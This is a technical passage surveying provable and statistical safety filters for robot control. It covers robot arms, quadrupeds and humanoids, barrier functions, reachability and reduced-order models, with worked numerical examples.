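
### What the state dimension leaves out

A walking robot obeys one set of equations while a foot is in the air and another once the foot touches the ground. A quadruped's four feet have 16 combinations of contacts, so a prediction over ten steps may have to consider as many as 16¹⁰ sequences, or about a trillion. A foot that comes down at 1 m/s also stops almost at once, so two states a moment apart can have very different speeds. A convex set that contains both states also contains everything between them, including combinations of position and speed that the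 robot never reaches. Grasping is similar, because a fingertip may stick to an object or slip along it, depending on friction that the robot cannot measure in advance.

*SafeMind* (2026), a control method for quadrupeds, uses separate barrier constraints for different contact modes. It presents its safety probability as a target rather than an unconditional guarantee, because impacts and brief losses of perception can violate the noise model.

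When a controller relies on camera images, the main obstacle is bounding the measurement error. The bound that Krasowski and colleagues assume would have to hold for every image the camera might record, in any light and with any object in view, and no model of the world is complete enough to provide it. The size of the input is a lesser obstacle, although a colour image of only 64 by 64 pixels already has 12,288 values.

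*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) works without a state estimate by learning a safety value directly from a humanoid's camera and its lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The thesis tests this in simulation. However, a proof about the robot's motion would still require a verified link between the images and the physical state.

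Engineers can measure perception errors and turn them into statistical bounds, for example with conformal prediction. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a set that contains a new sample with a chosen probability need not be close to the full reachable set. If the probability is 95%, the remaining 5% of outcomes can lie anywhere, including inside an obstacle.

Other agents enlarge the problem in one of two ways. The filter can add their positions and velocities to the state, which adds 20 variables for five pedestrians on a flat floor. Alternatively, it can treat every place they might reach as an obstacle. If a person can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction, that region has a radius of 1 m after half a second and 6 m after three seconds, enough to fill most rooms. The second approach therefore works for a machine that can stop within half a second, but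 not for one that needs three seconds. Stricter assumptions about how people move shrink the region, but the proof then covers only people who behave as assumed.

Some safety rules concern the order of events, so whether a state is allowed depends on what happened before. An example is "Do not enter the junction until the car that arrived first has left." Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and translate them into an automaton that records which parts of the rule the system has met. The verifier then has to examine combinations of system state and automaton state. If a robot must visit ten stations in any order before it may return to its dock, the automaton has to distinguish 1,024 possible subsets of visited stations. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined system can be exponentially larger than the original.

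### Robot arms and other large systems with simple structure

An arm with six joints has twelve state variables, six angles and six speeds, which is already too many for a grid. Yet *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, describes a safety shield with a hard guarantee for such an arm working near people. At every time step, the shield does the following:

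1. It takes one step of the motion the policy intends and appends a complete stopping manoeuvre.
2. It computes the space that each part of the arm could occupy during this motion, including measurement errors and delays, and encloses it in simple shapes.
3. It checks whether any of these shapes meets the space a person could occupy in the same time interval.
4. If none does, the arm executes the step. Otherwise it carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed the check.

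The collision check takes place in three-dimensional space, not the twelve-dimensional state space. With six arm segments, 20 shapes for the person's body and 50 time intervals, it needs 6,000 comparisons between simple shapes. A seventh joint and segment would add 1,000.

Thumm and colleagues also define a projection in this space. It searches for a target near the policy's original one that the arm can reach without a collision. The projection only reduces how often the arm has to stop, since the shield already provides safety.

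The method depends on each joint of the arm having its own motor and brake, which lets the arm follow a planned motion closely. It also depends on the arm being able to stop from any state, because a stopped arm is considered safe under the relevant industrial standard. The method can therefore use standstill in place of the large control-invariant set that other methods need, which is hard to compute. It guarantees only that the arm won't cause a collision, since a person can still walk into a stopped arm.

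Engineers can also compute reachable sets for a whole family of trajectories before deployment, as they did for the trajectory safeguard in the tunnel flights. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, researchers have applied the same kind of computation to arms with uncertain mass and inertia and to full vehicle dynamics. During operation, the number of trajectory parameters then matters more than the number of state variables, but the proof doesn't cover motions outside the family.

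Other kinds of structure make it possible to verify much larger systems. Researchers have used monotonicity to verify a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables, and linear dynamics to verify systems with more than 800. Energy grids, which Krasowski and colleagues list among the applications that need hard guarantees, might benefit in the same way. A grid can have thousands of nodes, but most connect to only a few neighbours, and linear equations describe the grid fairly well close to normal operation, so size alone need not rule out a proof. But the linear description becomes inaccurate after a large fault, when a safety filter would be needed most. Other researchers tested projection on a household with a battery and a heat pump, which is far too small to show whether a proof is feasible for a grid.

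### Filtering a simpler model

Dynamics are harder to ignore for most robots than for an arm, but a filter does not have to model every detail of them. Krasowski and colleagues note that the model can be much simpler than the real system as long as it is conformant. For example, a filter could treat a walking robot as a point that moves at a commanded velocity, while a separate controller moves the legs. The filter must then account for the difference between the commanded and actual velocity.

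*Safety of layered control systems via control barrier morphisms* (2026) sets out conditions under which this works. Let b be the safety margin of the simple model, and let V measure how badly the full system follows its commands. The conditions are

rate of change of V ≤ −λV
rate of change of b ≥ −αb − γV

The first says that the tracking error shrinks at a rate of at least λ. The second is the usual barrier condition, weakened in proportion to the tracking error. If λ is greater than α, the two can be combined into one barrier function for the full system:

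H = b − γV/(λ − α)

We can check this by inserting both conditions into the rate of change of H, which is then at least −αb − γV + λγV/(λ − α), or −αH after simplifying. The robot therefore stays safe if its initial margin is at least γ/(λ − α) times its initial tracking error. With α = 1, γ = 2 and λ = 3, that factor is 1, so a margin of 1 m covers an error of 0.6 m/s. If the legs respond more slowly and λ is only 1.5, the factor rises to 4, and the same error needs a margin of 2.4 m.

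The projection now involves only the simple model, however many joints the robot has. The hard part is now proving the first condition, which concerns the full system. Liu and Mallada (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions*, report that systematic methods for finding a suitable V exist only for fully actuated systems, which can accelerate in every direction they can move. Arms are fully actuated, but quadrotors and walking robots are not. A walking robot, for example, has no motor acting directly between its torso and the ground. They propose a weaker condition that lets the tracking error grow temporarily as long as it recovers within a set time, but they support it with only a proof-of-concept numerical experiment.

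A simple model can also be too simple for some situations. *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control* (Asadi and Sharma, 2026) describes a controller that changes the size of its model during operation. It uses the smallest model for which the planning problem still has a solution after allowing for the model's error. Asadi and Sharma prove that the full system stays safe if the method's conditions hold. The method saves the most computation when the system is far from danger, so the controller may still need a large model when danger is close.

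Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, ask how much safety a policy loses when it moves from the simple model to the full one. They consider systems in which influence runs in one direction. In their model of a quadrotor, for example, tilt affects position and speed, but not the reverse. The policy trains on position and speed alone, as if it could command the tilt directly. During deployment, a second controller turns the quadrotor to the commanded tilt.

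If the policy is safe in the simple model with probability at least 1 − δ, the full system is safe up to the end of the task with probability at least

1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

Here e₀ is the initial tilt error, and D is an upper bound on the total expected change in the commanded tilt over the task. The constant α (below 1) is the share of the error that remains after each step, and β measures how much error a change in the command adds. L measures how strongly a tilt error shifts the probabilities of the next position and speed.

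A modest change in the commanded tilt can make the bound useless. Suppose δ = 0.025, L = 2 per radian, α = β = 0.5 and e₀ = 0. If the commanded tilt changes by 0.02 radians in total, the guaranteed probability is 93.5%. If it changes by 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. In a long task with many turns, the total change will usually be larger than 0.5 radians.

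In simulation, Rabiei and colleagues trained a policy on four variables and used it to fly a six-variable quadrotor to a target on the edge of a forbidden region. They tested many settings of the tilt controller, each from 100 starting states. The quadrotor entered the forbidden region only when the controller was both slow and poorly damped. This supports the idea that good tracking preserves safety, but it does not test the bound. Their quadrotor equations contain no noise, so even a tiny tilt error is certain to lead to a different next state, and no finite L exists.

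### Quadrupeds and humanoids

The emergency stop that industrial standards take for granted cuts the power, which makes an arm safe but makes a walking robot fall over. A controller has to actively maintain the walking robot's safe state. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this difference the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. They found that established methods could certify the external part of the safety chain, such as the light curtain and the emergency stop button, but not the robot's own reaction to the stop signal. None of the filters described below comes with a proof that the robot will not fall.

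The result closest to a hard guarantee concerns collisions and joint limits. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, filter the joint velocities of TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid with 33 degrees of freedom. Their simple model says that each joint moves at its commanded velocity plus an unknown error. For a joint that is h radians from its limit, the filter requires

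commanded speed towards the limit ≤ αh − 1/ε

The term 1/ε adds a margin for the error. With α = 10 and ε = 10, the filter allows no further approach once the joint is 0.01 radians from the limit. The joint cannot pass its limit if the actual speed stays within 0.1 radians per second of the command, but it can overshoot by up to (0.3 − 0.1)/10 = 0.02 radians if the difference is as large as 0.3.

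The quadratic program is small enough to solve 2,000 times a second on the robot's own computer. In a simulation with links 20% heavier than the controller assumed, the left hand penetrated the torso by more than 5 cm without the filter and never touched it with the filter. An ordinary barrier filter without the 1/ε term prevented about half of the collisions. In the simulation, α values of 35 and above caused more collisions, although the formula suggests that a larger α reduces the overshoot. At those values the commands began to jitter and the robot followed them less accurately, so the error depends partly on the filter itself.

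On the real robot, which weighed 102 kg instead of the modeled 96 kg, the filter kept both hands within a set distance of the shoulders while the robot balanced on one leg. A separate controller kept the robot balanced, and the robot fell when Lee and colleagues removed that controller's torques. The safety guarantee assumes that the tracking error is bounded, but they tuned α and ε instead of deriving them from a proven bound, so they measured safety on the real robot but did not prove it.

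In one test of FAITH, a simulated humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom had to walk without any part of its body entering a protected region, such as the space around a person. With FAITH, it succeeded in 99.95% of 4,096 episodes (about two failures), compared with 80.4% without a filter. But a simple barrier filter that treated the robot as a moving point also reached 99.95%, with a task score only 8% lower than FAITH's.

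In a harder task, a push at the start of each episode threw the robot off balance. *FAITH* stayed out of the protected region in 85.5% of episodes and the best simple filter in 84.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. FAITH's task score was about 30% lower, partly because it learned to fall away from the person. Falling does not count as unsafe because the safety rule covers only harm to people. A rule that also covered damage to the robot would have produced different percentages. The tests on a real Unitree G1 humanoid were demonstrations without statistics.

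The choice of rule matters even more for a robot that has to jump. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses action projection on a Unitree Go2 quadruped, a robot with 36 state variables, which has to jump a 25 cm gap. In simulation, a learned opponent pushed the robot with forces of up to 30 newtons. A filter that only prevented failures was safe in 85.6% of 1,000 simulated episodes, but the robot reached the far side in only 0.8%. Also requiring the robot to reach the far side safely raised crossings to 87.4%, but many ended in a bad landing, and only 63.3% of episodes succeeded. The final version also requires the robot to remain safe after landing, and it succeeded in 86.9%. The filter also produced a successful jump on the real robot.

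Oh and colleagues prove that a filter with exact safety values keeps the robot in states from which it can still complete the task, under any allowed disturbance. The proof does not guarantee that the robot will ever jump. It also does not apply to the learned values, so the 86.9% success rate is only a measurement, and about one attempt in eight failed.

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) offers a statistical guarantee for a real quadruped, a Go2 that had to walk along a 3 m course with a sideways slope and slippery plates. The robot slid out of the safe region both without a filter and with a filter that assumed no disturbance. The probabilistic filter sets its margins from 5,000 steps of data recorded on the same course. Its guarantee depends on that course staying representative and on an external motion-capture system that tracked the robot's position, so it would not cover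 a robot walking on an unfamiliar slope with only its own sensors.
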